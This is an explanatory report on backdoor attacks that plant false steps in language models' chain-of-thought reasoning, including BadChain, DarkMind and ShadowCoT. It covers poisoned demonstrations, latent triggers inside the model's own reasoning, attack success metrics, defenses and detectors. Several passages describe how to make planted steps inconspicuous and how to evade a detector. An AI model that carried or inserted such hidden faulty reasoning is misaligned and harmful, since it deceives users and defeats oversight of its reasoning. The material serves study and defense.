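# Backdoors in the Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of Language Models

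## Chain-of-thought reasoning and how it can be backdoored

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes between a question and its answer. To price four pens and a notebook, for example, a model multiplies the price of a pen by four, adds the price of the notebook, and then gives the total. Models that write out their steps tend to do better on arithmetic, logic and programming problems than models that answer at once, and readers can check the steps. A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when a chosen cue, the trigger, is present. Several research groups have shown that an attacker can plant a backdoor in the reasoning itself, so that the model takes a false step when the trigger appears and carries the error through to its answer.

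### From worked examples to trained reasoning

Chain of thought began as a prompting technique. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google placed a few demonstrations before the question they wanted answered. Each demonstration contained a question, written-out reasoning and an answer. The model continued the pattern without any change to its weights, the numbers set by training. Researchers call learning a pattern from the prompt alone in-context learning. *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the first backdoor attack on this kind of prompting, represents a demonstration as a list [q, x₁, …, x_M, a], where q is the question, x₁ to x_M are the M reasoning steps and a is the correct answer. Self-consistency, a common refinement of chain-of-thought prompting, samples several chains for one question and takes the majority answer.

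A reasoning model needs no demonstrations because its developer has trained it to write a long chain of thought for any hard question, usually in a marked thought block before a separate answer block. OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 are early examples, and much of the research on attacks uses them. The text of the chain, as a reader or an automated monitor sees it, is called a reasoning trace. Some providers show users the whole trace and others show only a summary, so a user may never see a false step.

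*Thought-Transfer* (2026), a paper on poisoned training data, describes chain-of-thought reasoning as two sampling steps. Given a question q, the model θ first samples a chain c from θ(· | q), and then samples a response r from θ(· | q, c). Because r depends on c, an attacker who changes c can change r without changing the question. But r also depends on q, and the formula does not specify how much c influences r. This is the problem of faithfulness, the degree to which a chain reflects the computation that produced the answer. A model with low faithfulness can write sound steps and then give an answer that does not follow from them, so reading its chain would not protect users against a backdoor.

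### What a backdoor changes

Poisoning means tampering with training data or demonstrations to plant a behavior. The training data is usually for fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training that adapts an existing model to a task. Xu and Parhi (2025), in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models*, treat a backdoor as a special case of data poisoning in which the attacker hides a trigger in the training set and uses it later. In their example, a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative in tone labels ordinary sentences correctly but mislabels any sentence containing a meaningless string that the attacker added to the training examples. This definition is too narrow for this report because it excludes BadChain, which involves no training, although Xu and Parhi list it among attacks on the training phase.

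Suppose a model is asked for the total price of four pens at 3 dollars each and a notebook at 5 dollars. A sound chain of thought calculates 4 × 3 = 12 dollars for the pens, adds the notebook to get 12 + 5 = 17 dollars, and answers 17. If the question also contains a trigger, a model with an ordinary backdoor returns a fixed output, such as 100, whatever the question is. A model with a reasoning-level backdoor, which acts on the reasoning steps and not only on the final answer, writes the same steps up to 17 dollars, then adds a 10 percent sales tax of 1.70 dollars and answers 18.70. There is no tax in the question, but the arithmetic is correct in every step, the total is about the expected size, and the answer follows from the steps before it.

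Truong and Le (2026) draw the same contrast between token-level backdoors, where the trigger produces a particular word, choice or class, and reasoning-level ones, where the model inserts malicious steps into its chain. They judge the reasoning-level kind substantially harder to detect. The pens suggest one reason: the planted answer changes with the question, so a filter has no fixed output to look for. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ShadowCoT*, put the scheme in one line:

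M′(Q ⊕ τ) → C′ → y_wrong

The compromised model M′ receives a question Q with a trigger τ attached, writes an altered chain C′, and gives a wrong answer. Other attacks make the chain needlessly long or remove it, but leave the answer unchanged. A latent trigger can appear in the model's own reasoning instead of in the question.

### Where an attacker can work

An attacker can tamper with the demonstrations in a prompt, with the instructions of a customized model, or with training data or weights. These methods differ considerably in the access they require and in how many people a single attack reaches.

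An attacker who tampers with demonstrations needs to control only the prompt. Xiang and colleagues assume no access to training data or weights, so the attack also works on commercial models that outsiders can reach only through a paid interface. They suggest that the attacker could be a dishonest seller of prompt-writing services, or an eavesdropper who has compromised a chatbot or some other tool that formats the user's input. Both are possible, but the attacker must also get the trigger into the later question, and few users will type a rare phrase or an odd string of characters unprompted. The seller therefore needs some continuing control over what the customer sends. The eavesdropper has that control, but could also use it to rewrite the question outright. Reasoning models write their steps without demonstrations, so the attack is possible only where somebody still supplies them.

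The second route uses platforms that let a developer write standing instructions for a commercial model and publish the result as a product. *DarkMind* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's GPT Store as its main case and puts the number of community-made models there at more than 3 million. The attacker is the developer, who needs only an account and the ability to write instructions, and doesn't have to train the model, access its weights or intercept anyone's messages. The trigger can be latent, so the attacker doesn't have to get an unusual phrase into a user's question. Of the three routes, this one requires the least from the attacker, and one set of instructions reaches everyone who uses the product. Its weakness is that the platform's operator can read the whole attack, which is stored in plain text on the platform's servers. Guo and colleagues report that their instructions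 still got past the platform's safety measures, though they did not release the product to the public.

Tampering with training data or weights takes more work and lasts longer. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, describe an attacker who uploads a dataset or an already fine-tuned model to a public hub and advertises good results on reasoning tasks. An attacker who uploads a fine-tuned model has full control over it, while one who uploads a dataset must hope that someone else trains on it. *Thought-Transfer* describes a way to make that more likely. The attacker alters only some of the reasoning traces in a sound dataset and posts it on GitHub or Hugging Face, and people have a reason to use it because training on it does improve their models. Anyone can upload to these sites, so the realistic attackers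 include strangers as well as insiders. The realistic victims are people who build on open models and open data. A company that trains a closed model on data it has checked is much harder to reach.

Researchers disagree about how much checking the training data helps. Foerster and colleagues argue that questions and answers are easy to verify but reasoning traces are not, because ordinary traces "often contain mistakes, or roundabout reasoning" and developers accept them anyway. Others hold that poisoned data leaves signs that an audit of the training set can detect. The first view looks stronger for attacks that alter only the traces, because a developer who filters a dataset by checking final answers will keep every example with a correct answer, whatever its reasoning steps contain.

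Defenders often use a coarser division. *Critical-CoT* (2026), in which Truong and Le present their defense, separates attacks planted by in-context examples from attacks planted by fine-tuning. This matters because a defense against one kind may not work against the other. Thought Purity, an earlier method that trains a model to recognize in-context attacks, does not work against fine-tuning attacks. Instructions in a customized model are closer to in-context attacks, since the model reads them as text and its weights don't change.

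### A classification by what happens to the reasoning

The literature has one dedicated survey. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reasoning*, sorted the attacks not by the attacker's access but by what becomes of the model's reasoning, and they kept the scheme in the revised version of July 2026, which appears to be the latest survey of its kind. They use three classes:

- In an associative attack the trigger leads straight to the planted behavior and the model bypasses its reasoning. One example is Breaking of Thought, by Zihao Zhu and colleagues, which makes a reasoning model answer without thinking first.
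- In a passive attack the model reasons, but follows a rule that the attacker has embedded. ShadowCoT and DarkMind both belong here.
- In an active attack the model generalizes a flawed pattern from poisoned examples, as in BadChain.

The revised version adds a procedure for classifying new attacks. If the attack bypasses reasoning, it is associative. If it works through reasoning and an explicit rule drives the effect, it is passive. If poisoned examples lead the model to abstract a bad pattern and reuse it, the attack is active.

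The scheme is useful for orientation, and it shows that an associative attack can leave no trace for a monitor to read, which a list of access routes would miss. But its classes are less distinct than the procedure suggests. ShadowCoT changes a model's weights and DarkMind changes a paragraph of instructions, yet both count as passive, so a defender learns little from the class about where to look. The difference between passive and active attacks can also be small. An older attack by Boxin Wang and colleagues poisons demonstrations as BadChain does, but without adding a false reasoning step, and Hu and colleagues classify it as passive and BadChain as active. They also list DarkMind's point of entry as the user's prompt, whereas Guo and colleagues describe it as the developer's instructions. A few entries are not backdoors in the sense used here. One is a prompting method that recovers knowledge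 a developer had tried to erase from a model, and it has no hidden trigger.

### What counts as success

Nearly every paper on these attacks reports two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers when no trigger is present, and it shows whether the attack has damaged the model in ordinary use. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack works, but the definition of success varies. A study may count a success when the planted step appears in the chain, when the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, or when it gives any wrong answer.

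| Study | Measure | What the measure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | ASR | Responses that carry out the planted step, whether or not the rest of the solution is right |
| Xiang and colleagues | ASRt | Final answers that match the attacker's target exactly |
| Guo and colleagues | ASRt, for two of five trigger types | Any wrong answer, once the trigger has activated |
| Guo and colleagues | ASRt, for the other three | The attacker's chosen answer, once the trigger has activated |
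| Breaking of Thought | BoT-ASR | Triggered inputs on which the model skips its reasoning |

The choice of measure can change the result greatly. When Xiang and colleagues attacked Llama2 on MATH, a set of competition problems, the model produced the planted step on 82.4% of triggered questions but the exact target answer on only 5.0%. The target was the correct answer multiplied by a fixed factor, so the model had to solve the problem to produce it, and Llama2 solved only about a third of these problems without an attack. For GPT-4 on the easier school problems of GSM8K, the two figures were 97.0% and 89.0%. The stricter measure therefore depends on the model's skill as well as the strength of the attack, which matters for any claim that better reasoners are easier to backdoor.

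Counting wrong answers can overstate an attack's success, because models also make mistakes without an attack. On true-or-false questions, the attacker's target is the wrong answer. Xiang and colleagues ran the older attack by Wang and colleagues on GPT-3.5 with such questions and recorded success rates of 0.0% by the looser measure and 31.9% by the stricter one. But GPT-3.5 got 26.5% of those questions wrong with no attack, so most of the 31.9% may be ordinary error. In tests by Guo and colleagues, Llama3 answered 21.8% of MATH questions correctly and 78.2% incorrectly without a trigger, yet a trigger that needs only a wrong answer to succeed scored 50.4%. That score is hard to reconcile with the definition of success unless the triggered questions were easier.

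The usual measures miss some attacks. Hu and colleagues point to BadReasoner, which makes a model reason at great length but still answer correctly, so clean accuracy stays high and the ordinary success rate stays near zero even when the attack works as intended. ShadowCoT has reported rates of 94.4% for attack success and 88.4% for hijacking the reasoning. Hu and colleagues also give typical ranges for their classes of attack, around 95% for associative, 80% to 95% for passive and 60% to 90% for active. These ranges do not rank the classes, because they rest on the best figure each paper reports on its own benchmarks, and because making a model skip its reasoning is quite different from making it reach a particular false sum.

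Even rerunning an attack directly can give a misleading comparison. Guo and colleagues tested BadChain alongside their own attack and found that it succeeded 10% of the time on arithmetic and commonsense questions, compared with the 97.0% average that Xiang and colleagues had reported for GPT-4. Guo and colleagues attributed the difference to using one demonstration, where the original used several. They also used a stricter measure of success, whereas the 97.0% comes from the looser of Xiang and colleagues' two measures. On the stricter of those two, the original attack's success rate against GPT-4 ranged from 47.1% to 96.2%, depending on the task and setup. Even the lowest of these rates is far above 10%, so the single demonstration probably does account for most of the drop.

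## BadChain: a false step taught through worked examples

BadChain started this line of research. Xiang and colleagues presented it at a NeurIPS workshop on backdoors in 2023 and published the full paper at ICLR in 2024. An older attack by Boxin Wang and colleagues worked on simple tasks such as judging the tone of a sentence, but it mostly failed on multi-step reasoning problems. BadChain adds one line to each poisoned demonstration, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two attacks.

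### The poisoned demonstration

A chain-of-thought prompt consists of several demonstrations followed by the user's question, q₀. A clean demonstration has the form

d = [q, x₁, …, x_M, a]

and the attacker rewrites some of the demonstrations as

d̃ = [q + t, x₁, …, x_M, x*, ã]

where t is the trigger, x* is the planted step and ã is the altered answer. The original steps stay as they were. The attacker also adds the trigger to the user's question, which becomes q₀ + t. A model that has picked up the pattern solves the question properly, writes a step like x*, and gives the answer that follows from it.

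In one of the paper's demonstrations, the question is how many trees some workers planted if a grove had 15 trees before and 21 after. The clean version calculates 21 − 15 = 6 and answers 6. The poisoned version has the trigger after the question, follows the same calculation with an extra step, 6 × 2.1 = 12.6, and answers 12.6. If the prompt ends with the earlier question about four pens and a notebook, a model that follows the pattern answers 17 dollars when the trigger is absent. When the trigger is attached, the model still works out the correct total of 17 but then multiplies it by 2.1 and answers 35.70.

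Xiang and colleagues chose the factor 2.1 arbitrarily and used equally simple operations on other tasks. On multiple-choice questions the planted step moves the answer to the next letter of the alphabet, on true-or-false questions it reverses the answer, and on a task about joining letters it writes the letters backwards. Some of the results are absurd, such as a count of 12.6 trees and, in one multiple-choice demonstration, an answer of F to a question that offers only A to E. The planted steps are also easy to spot. When the trigger is a phrase, the arithmetic step begins with that phrase, and the true-or-false step states that the answer is reversed because the phrase is in the question. An attacker could choose a less conspicuous operation, such as the sales tax in the earlier example, but Xiang and colleagues did not test how the success rate depends on the choice of operation.

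### Models, tasks and triggers

Xiang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM2 and Meta's Llama2, all current in 2023. Three of the six benchmarks, GSM8K, ASDiv and MATH, contain mathematics problems. GSM8K and ASDiv consist of school word problems, and from MATH the researchers used only the easier algebra. CSQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, StrategyQA has true-or-false questions that require several facts, and Letter requires the model to join the last letters of four words. The test sets ranged from 597 to 2,290 questions for the three commercial models, but from only 100 to 229 for Llama2 because of limited computing power.

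The trigger in each attack was either a short string of punctuation that looks like a face, which a spelling checker might remove, or a phrase of two to five rare words. To find a phrase, Xiang and colleagues asked a language model for a rare one that wouldn't change the answers when added after the questions. An irrelevant phrase suits the attacker because it should affect the model's response only through the backdoor.

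Averaged over all tasks and both triggers, the planted step took effect on 97.0% of triggered questions for GPT-4 and 76.6% for Llama2, the lowest rate of the four models. Self-consistency with a vote over ten chains gave no protection, and neither did a method that splits each problem into smaller questions. On GSM8K, Llama2 carried out the planted step 62.2% of the time with the splitting method and 65.7% with standard prompting.

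The paper describes the loss of clean accuracy as negligible in most cases. This is true for GPT-4, which fell from 91.2% to 90.9% on GSM8K with the punctuation trigger, but less so for the weaker models. GPT-3.5 fell from 59.6% to 42.6% on MATH with the same trigger, and Llama2 fell from 49.6% to 30.5% on GSM8K with the phrase trigger. A customer who tested a purchased prompt on ordinary questions could notice losses that large.

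### Why the planted step matters

To test what the extra step contributes, Xiang and colleagues ran two versions of the older attack by Wang and colleagues, which changes the answer without adding a step to explain the change. One version keeps the ordinary reasoning steps in its demonstrations, and the other has only questions and answers. Neither succeeded more than 18.3% of the time on any model or task. On GSM8K with GPT-4, the version with reasoning steps succeeded 4.8% of the time, compared with 97.0% for BadChain.

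The comparison somewhat favors BadChain, since this measure depends on the planted step and the baselines have none to copy. But the gap is nearly as wide on the stricter measure of exact target answers, where the baseline scores 4.8% and BadChain 89.0%. The baselines do reach 42.4% on that measure for PaLM2 on StrategyQA, but with the same prompt PaLM2 got 39.4% of the questions wrong even without a trigger.

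A baseline demonstration about the trees gives steps that lead to 6 and then an answer of 12.6, with nothing to connect them. To learn the attack, the model would have to infer the factor 2.1 from a few number pairs and then override a sound calculation it had just written. Xiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which demonstrations overrode the usual meaning of a label when large models did a classification task, and argue that a coherent series of reasoning steps is much harder to override. BadChain avoids this conflict because the model keeps its calculation and adds one more operation, which the demonstrations have already spelled out.

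For their second piece of evidence, they gave GPT-4 GSM8K questions with a phrase trigger and the same poisoned demonstrations, and asked it to interpret the phrase. In most cases GPT-4 described the phrase as signalling a "specific operation to the standard calculation" and said the operation would not normally apply. When given the baseline's demonstrations instead, it answered that the phrase "does not seem to have any significant role in the questions", although it noted that some of the answers had been changed inconsistently.

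This supports the account, but less strongly than the success rates do. The paper shows examples without counts, and a model's explanation of its behavior may not match the process that produced it. Asking for an explanation also disrupted the attack in some responses, where GPT-4 explained the planted rule correctly but then left it out of its solution. In one, it calculated the altered answer of 126%, judged that a percentage above 100 made no sense in the question, and dropped the step.

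Xiang and colleagues say that a defender cannot use such questions to detect the attack, because the defender does not know the trigger. That conclusion seems hasty, because a defender who does not know the trigger could still ask whether the demonstrations contain any step that the question does not justify. *Critical-CoT* later trained models to do this kind of check.

### How many examples, and where the trigger goes

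The attacker has to decide how many demonstrations to poison. For GPT-4, Xiang and colleagues poisoned four of eight on GSM8K, five of six on StrategyQA and two of four on Letter. Poisoning more generally raised the success rate, but beyond some point GPT-4's accuracy on clean questions fell to nearly zero, presumably because too few clean demonstrations remained to show that the extra step depends on the trigger. GPT-3.5, by contrast, still answered 69.0% of clean questions correctly with the punctuation trigger in all eight GSM8K demonstrations, compared with 72.2% without an attack. The best number therefore varies by model, but tests on twenty questions were enough to identify it.

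Contrary to the pattern, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on CSQA dipped when four or five of the seven demonstrations were poisoned. Xiang and colleagues replaced the demonstrations one at a time and traced the dip to a single example. They suspect this example resembles something in GPT-4's training data, but they could not check because OpenAI does not publish that data.

The total number of examples also matters. When Guo and colleagues gave BadChain a single demonstration, its success rate fell to about 10%. The two baselines reached only 3%, and DarkMind reached 96% with no demonstrations. They attribute BadChain's drop to the single example, which is plausible because the model then has no repetition from which to learn that the trigger and the extra step belong together. But the comparison with DarkMind is uneven, because DarkMind's rule is written in the instructions, while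 BadChain's must be inferred from examples. An attacker who controls the prompt also has no reason to stop at one example. The result shows that BadChain depends on repetition, but 10% should not be read as its usual success rate.

BadChain is also sensitive to the trigger's position, at least in arithmetic. In the main experiments, the trigger comes at the end of the question in both the demonstrations and the user's prompt. Xiang and colleagues then moved it in the user's prompt only and tested GPT-4 on 100 questions per task. The table gives the share of triggered questions on which the planted step took effect.

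| Trigger position in the user's question | GSM8K | ASDiv | MATH | CSQA | StrategyQA | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End, as in the demonstrations | 97.0% | 95.6% | 82.4% | 99.6% | 99.1% | 92.6% |
| Middle | 6.0% | 17.0% | 46.0% | 99.0% | 100.0% | 91.0% |
| Beginning | 10.0% | 27.0% | 75.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 91.0% |

On GSM8K, the attack almost stops working. Much of the drop comes from the mismatch in trigger position between the demonstrations and the question, because the success rate was 65.9% when the trigger was in the middle of both. GPT-4 seems to have learned the trigger's position as well as its wording. It is unclear why this holds for school arithmetic but not for commonsense questions, and the paper does not explain it.

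An attacker who edits the prompt directly can put the trigger at the end. The result is more of an obstacle to an attacker who hopes the trigger will arrive another way, such as in a passage the user pastes in. It also suggests that a provider could take a simple precaution for arithmetic by adding a standard sentence after every question, so that no trigger comes last. Xiang and colleagues did not test this, and an attacker who knew of it could adjust the demonstrations to match.

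### Shuffling the demonstrations

BadChain does not change the model's weights, so defenses that inspect or repair a trained model have nothing to detect or fix. Xiang and colleagues therefore proposed two defenses that alter the prompt. Shuffle randomly reorders the reasoning steps in each demonstration, so that x₁, x₂, x₃ might become x₃, x₁, x₂. Shuffle++ scrambles the words across all the steps, making the reasoning nonsense but leaving the question and answer readable. Both are meant to break the link between the planted step and the altered answer.

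On GSM8K, the Shuffle defense cut the attack's success rate against GPT-4 from 97.0% to 37.7%, but it also cut the model's accuracy on clean prompts from 91.2% to 83.6%. Shuffle++ cut the success rate to 0.4% and the accuracy to 53.5%. A provider would have to apply either defense to every prompt because it cannot tell which ones are poisoned. Few providers would accept that loss of accuracy.

Xiang and colleagues' results for the defenses are mixed, although they conclude that the defenses are ineffective overall. Each cell in the table below gives the success rate followed by clean accuracy, both for GPT-4. The last column is the baseline whose demonstrations contain only questions and answers.

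| Task | No defense | Shuffle | Shuffle++ | Baseline without reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.0% / 91.2% | 37.7% / 83.6% | 0.4% / 53.5% | 0.0% / 91.2% |
| ASDiv | 95.6% / 91.4% | 37.8% / 84.5% | 0.8% / 55.4% | 0.1% / 90.4% |
| MATH | 82.4% / 71.5% | 26.0% / 60.6% | 0.0% / 48.6% | 0.0% / 35.0% |
| CSQA | 99.6% / 86.2% | 63.4% / 86.4% | 5.3% / 82.4% | 3.1% / 86.4% |
| StrategyQA | 99.1% / 82.8% | 48.7% / 81.1% | 0.7% / 79.0% | 0.0% / 74.5% |
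| Letter | 92.6% / 97.0% | 75.6% / 83.3% | 20.9% / 61.8% | 2.0% / 7.7% |

Shuffle++ was a workable defense for GPT-4 on the two commonsense tasks, where it nearly eliminated the attack and lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points. It did much more damage to accuracy on a newer model. When *Critical-CoT* retested both methods on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, Shuffle++ reduced the attack's success rate on CSQA from 90.4% to 3.8% but also reduced accuracy from 88.1% to 46.3%. On GSM8K, the retest agreed with the original results, and the loss of accuracy was even greater. The success rate was 32.6% and accuracy 68.7% with Shuffle, compared with 2.2% and 31.6% with Shuffle++.

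Some of the accuracy lost under Shuffle may come from how Xiang and colleagues implemented it. Their formula keeps the answer at the end, but in their printed examples the sentence stating the answer is shuffled with the other steps, so some demonstrations give the answer before the reasoning. A model that copies this order loses the benefit of working through the problem before answering.

The last column suggests a simpler defense that the paper does not discuss. If a provider deletes the reasoning steps from a BadChain prompt, only questions with triggers and altered answers remain, which is essentially the baseline. GPT-4 ignored the trigger in such prompts and still solved 91.2% of clean GSM8K questions, the same as without an attack. Deletion would therefore beat both kinds of shuffling on GSM8K, ASDiv and CSQA. It would fail badly on MATH and Letter, where GPT-4 evidently needed worked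 reasoning in the prompt. Models since trained to reason without demonstrations should lose less accuracy, though this still needs a direct test.

### Tests on later models

Other groups have rerun BadChain on newer models, with uneven results. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, tested it on the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families and counted how often the planted step appeared. Llama-3 70B produced the step on 99.2% of triggered GSM8K questions but only 22.9% of those in ASDiv, although both datasets consist of school arithmetic. The benchmark also reports an accuracy of 0.9% for the attacked model on GSM8K. This figure almost certainly describes triggered questions rather than ordinary use, because it and the 99.2% add up to about 100%.

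The benchmark's results differ from the original study's even on a model they share. For Llama-2 70B on CSQA with the punctuation trigger, Xiang and colleagues reported a success rate of 66.4%, while *BackdoorLLM* reported 12.9%. On GSM8K, *BackdoorLLM* reported the higher rate, 94.7% compared with 65.7%. Xiang and colleagues tested this model on only 122 CSQA questions, but the sampling error for that many is about four percentage points, far too small to explain the gap. Small differences in the prompt seem to matter a good deal, and a success rate for BadChain is hard to interpret without knowing the model, the task and the exact demonstrations.

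Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, ran BadChain on two Llama models and two sizes of Qwen3, a family of reasoning models from 2025. Success rates ranged from 29.0%, for Llama3 8B on CSQA, to 99.8%, for Llama3.3 70B on Letter. They report a single rate that does not separate the planted step from the exact target answer, so their figures are only roughly comparable with the earlier ones. In the tests for *Critical-CoT*, undefended GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B produced the planted step more than 80% of the time. So training a model to reason on its own has not made it immune to poisoned demonstrations in the prompt. All three reruns used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so they don't show how the strongest commercial models of 2026 would respond.

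### Detecting the planted step

Park and colleagues also proposed a way to detect BadChain from the model's own probabilities. A step such as 6 × 2.1 = 12.6 is likely when the poisoned prompt comes before it and very unlikely otherwise. For each token r_t of the reasoning (a token is a word or part of one), their detector compares its probability given the prompt x and the earlier reasoning with its probability given the earlier reasoning alone:

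s_t = log P(r_t | x, r_<t) − log P(r_t | r_<t)

Ordinary reasoning also takes names and numbers from the question, so a few high scores prove nothing. The detector therefore keeps a running total,

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + s_t − k)

with the allowance k set to 2, and flags the response if the total passes 8.5. With natural logarithms, a token that the prompt makes a hundred times likelier has a score of 4.6 and adds 2.6 to the total. Four such tokens in a row are enough to raise the alarm, while a single one soon fades.

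The detector separated attacked from clean responses almost perfectly on Llama3 8B and Qwen3 8B. An older filter, which looks for words that make the text less predictable, did little better than chance on GSM8K. This supports the common view that such filters miss fluent planted steps. Computing the second probability takes one extra pass through the model, which took less than half a second in these tests. The method needs access to token probabilities, so for commercial models, mainly the provider can use it.

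Park and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by moving the false step to the start of the reasoning, since the detector ignores the first ten tokens, where its scores are unstable. On GSM8K this reduced Qwen3 8B's attack success rate from 54.8% to 3.2%, and they conclude that an attacker must choose between staying hidden and succeeding. That conclusion is too strong. Their early arithmetic step multiplies the original number of trees and ends with −10.5 trees planted, so a better-designed attack might have succeeded more often. On StrategyQA, where the early step only announces that the answer will be reversed, Qwen3 32B's attack success rate rose from 97.0% to 99.8%. The detector caught about a quarter of these attacks at a setting that wrongly flags 5% of clean responses. For Llama3.3 70B on the same task, the attack still succeeded 60.0% of the time and the detector caught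 almost none.

### The need to control the prompt

The main objection to BadChain concerns its threat model, the assumptions about what an attacker can do. As *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* points out, the attacker must be able to edit the user's prompt, which makes poisoned demonstrations largely unnecessary. Xiang and colleagues also want clean questions to receive normal answers, but an attacker who intercepts the prompt can achieve this by leaving those questions alone. The backdoor is useful mainly when one person supplies the demonstrations once and the trigger arrives later by another route. That is easier to imagine for commonsense questions, where the position of the trigger hardly matters, than for arithmetic.

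A related objection is that people would notice the planted step. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a model correctly calculates that someone earned 40 dollars picking strawberries and then, after an odd phrase, doubles the amount to 80. Xiang and colleagues answer that people are unlikely to catch such a step in three situations: the problem is too hard for the user to check, another program uses the output without showing it to anyone, or the user submits a large batch and reads only a few responses. The second situation is the most convincing. In the first, the user may still wonder why the solution ends with an unexplained multiplication. In the third, the few responses the user reads would reveal the attack unless the attacker triggered it rarely.

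The attack would be far more practical if the trigger were a word that users type anyway. Guo and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on StrategyQA, setting up both BadChain and DarkMind to answer "false" whenever a very common English word appeared in the question. DarkMind produced the target answer 93% of the time and BadChain 52%. If the correct answer to about half of the questions is "false", a model with no backdoor would score close to 50%, so BadChain's demonstrations may have had almost no effect. BadChain therefore seems to depend on a rare trigger. A common word probably also occurs in the clean demonstrations, where no planted step follows it, so the model has no consistent pattern to learn.

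## DarkMind: cues that appear only in the model's own reasoning

In DarkMind, a malicious developer writes hidden rules into a customized model's instructions. The rules take effect when a chosen pattern, such as a plus sign or a common word, appears in the model's own reasoning steps. Unlike BadChain, the attack needs no unusual phrase in the user's question, so a filter that checks the user's input cannot detect it.

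Zhen Guo and Reza Tourani described DarkMind in January 2025, and Guo and colleagues later published a revised version. In *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) had already hidden rules in a developer's instructions. Most of their rules respond to a word or sentence structure in the user's text. In one version, though, the model first names the topic of a news item and then judges whether its tone is positive or negative, and a hidden rule fixes that judgment for one topic. The cue is then a label that the model has just written. GPT-4 gave the attacker's answer for 93% to 100% of the triggered news items, depending on the topic and the target. DarkMind applies the idea to longer reasoning, where the cue can appear at any step and an early change affects everything after it.

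### Instant and retrospective triggers

Guo and colleagues divide latent triggers by when the change happens. An instant trigger changes the step in which the cue appears. In the notation of BadChain's demonstrations, x₁ to x_M are the sound steps and a is the correct answer. If the cue turns up at step i, the model writes

[q, x₁, …, x_{i−1}, x̃_i, …, x̃_M, ã]

where the tilde marks every step that the rule alters, directly or by carrying the error forward. A retrospective trigger leaves the sound steps alone. The model finishes its reasoning, looks back for the cue and, if it finds one, adds a further step x*:

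[q, x₁, …, x_M, x*, ã]

This is the form of a poisoned BadChain demonstration, but without the trigger phrase in the question.

Suppose an instant rule adds 1 to the left operand of every addition. For (4 + 3) × 10, the model calculates (4 + 1) + 3 = 8 and then 8 × 10 = 80 instead of 70. The multiplication itself is correct, but it turns an error of 1 into an error of 10. In the example of the pens and the notebook, the same rule turns 12 + 5 = 17 dollars into 18. That question contains no plus sign, but solving it requires an addition, so rewording it would not help the user.

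Two of the five variants are instant. The operator trigger replaces one arithmetic operator with another, such as a plus with a minus, and the operand trigger shifts a number by a constant when an addition occurs, as in the example. The other three are retrospective. The insertion trigger multiplies the result by a fixed factor if a chosen operator appears in the steps. The common-word trigger moves a multiple-choice answer to the next letter or reverses a true-or-false answer. In the letter-joining task, the character trigger reverses the result if it contains a chosen letter.

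The attacker does not have to alter the question, but has less control as a result. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this, but it weakens the arithmetic variants more than they admit. A model that gets most additions wrong misbehaves in more than a few chosen cases, and a customer who checked a handful of sums would notice. A rarer cue would hide the attack better but would also affect fewer answers.

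### Tests on five models

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama3 on eight datasets. Six are the BadChain benchmarks. The other two are SVAMP, which contains school word problems, and AQuA-RAT, which contains multiple-choice mathematics problems. They measured clean accuracy on 200 questions per model. They tested the attack on 100 questions per trigger type and repeated each trial three times.

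They report two measures. The first, trigger recognition or TSR, is an F1 score:

TSR = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of activations in which the cue was present. Recall is the share of questions with the cue in which the rule activated. The second measure, ASRt, is the success rate after activation. It counts any wrong answer as a success for the two instant variants and uses the stricter count for the other three. The table gives the results for GPT-4o with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

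| Variant | Dataset | Recognition (F1) | Success after activation | Clean accuracy without and with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | GSM8K | 100.0% | 94.5% | 93.9%, 93.0% |
| Operand | GSM8K | 96.0% | 90.5% | 93.9%, 92.5% |
| Insertion | GSM8K | 100.0% | 92.5% | 93.9%, 93.5% |
| Common word | CSQA | 85.6% | 67.2% | 73.0%, 69.6% |
| Common word | StrategyQA | 94.2% | 68.6% | 84.7%, 82.5% |
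| Character | Letter | 100.0% | 95.1% | 98.5%, 98.0% |

The common-word trigger has a lower success rate than the others because its target depends on the correct answer, which the model does not always find. GPT-4o solves only 73.0% of CSQA questions without an attack, so 67.2% is close to the highest rate possible there. The stronger models generally followed the hidden rules more reliably, and they lost less accuracy on clean questions. Guo and colleagues call this loss negligible, which is fair for GPT-4o but not for the weaker models. The operator trigger cut Llama3's accuracy on GSM8K from 65.3% to 49.2%, and the operand trigger cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on ASDiv from 85.8% to 57.9%.

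Self-consistency did not help the user. With five sampled chains per question, average recognition on the arithmetic datasets rose by one to two percentage points. This is because the same instructions precede every chain, so the majority vote is among chains that all follow the hidden rule. Adding one or three worked examples to the prompt changed GPT-4o's results by only about one percentage point.

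To see where in a chain the rule acts, Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o 125 GSM8K questions with the operand trigger. The model altered 9 of the 19 additions in step 1 (47.4%), 14 of the 27 in step 2 (51.9%) and 30 of the 32 in step 3 (93.8%). The rate stayed at 90% or above in later steps, though few chains were that long. Over all steps, GPT-4o left 27 of 102 additions unchanged. Recognition on GSM8K is still 96.0%, presumably because a question counts if at least one addition is altered.

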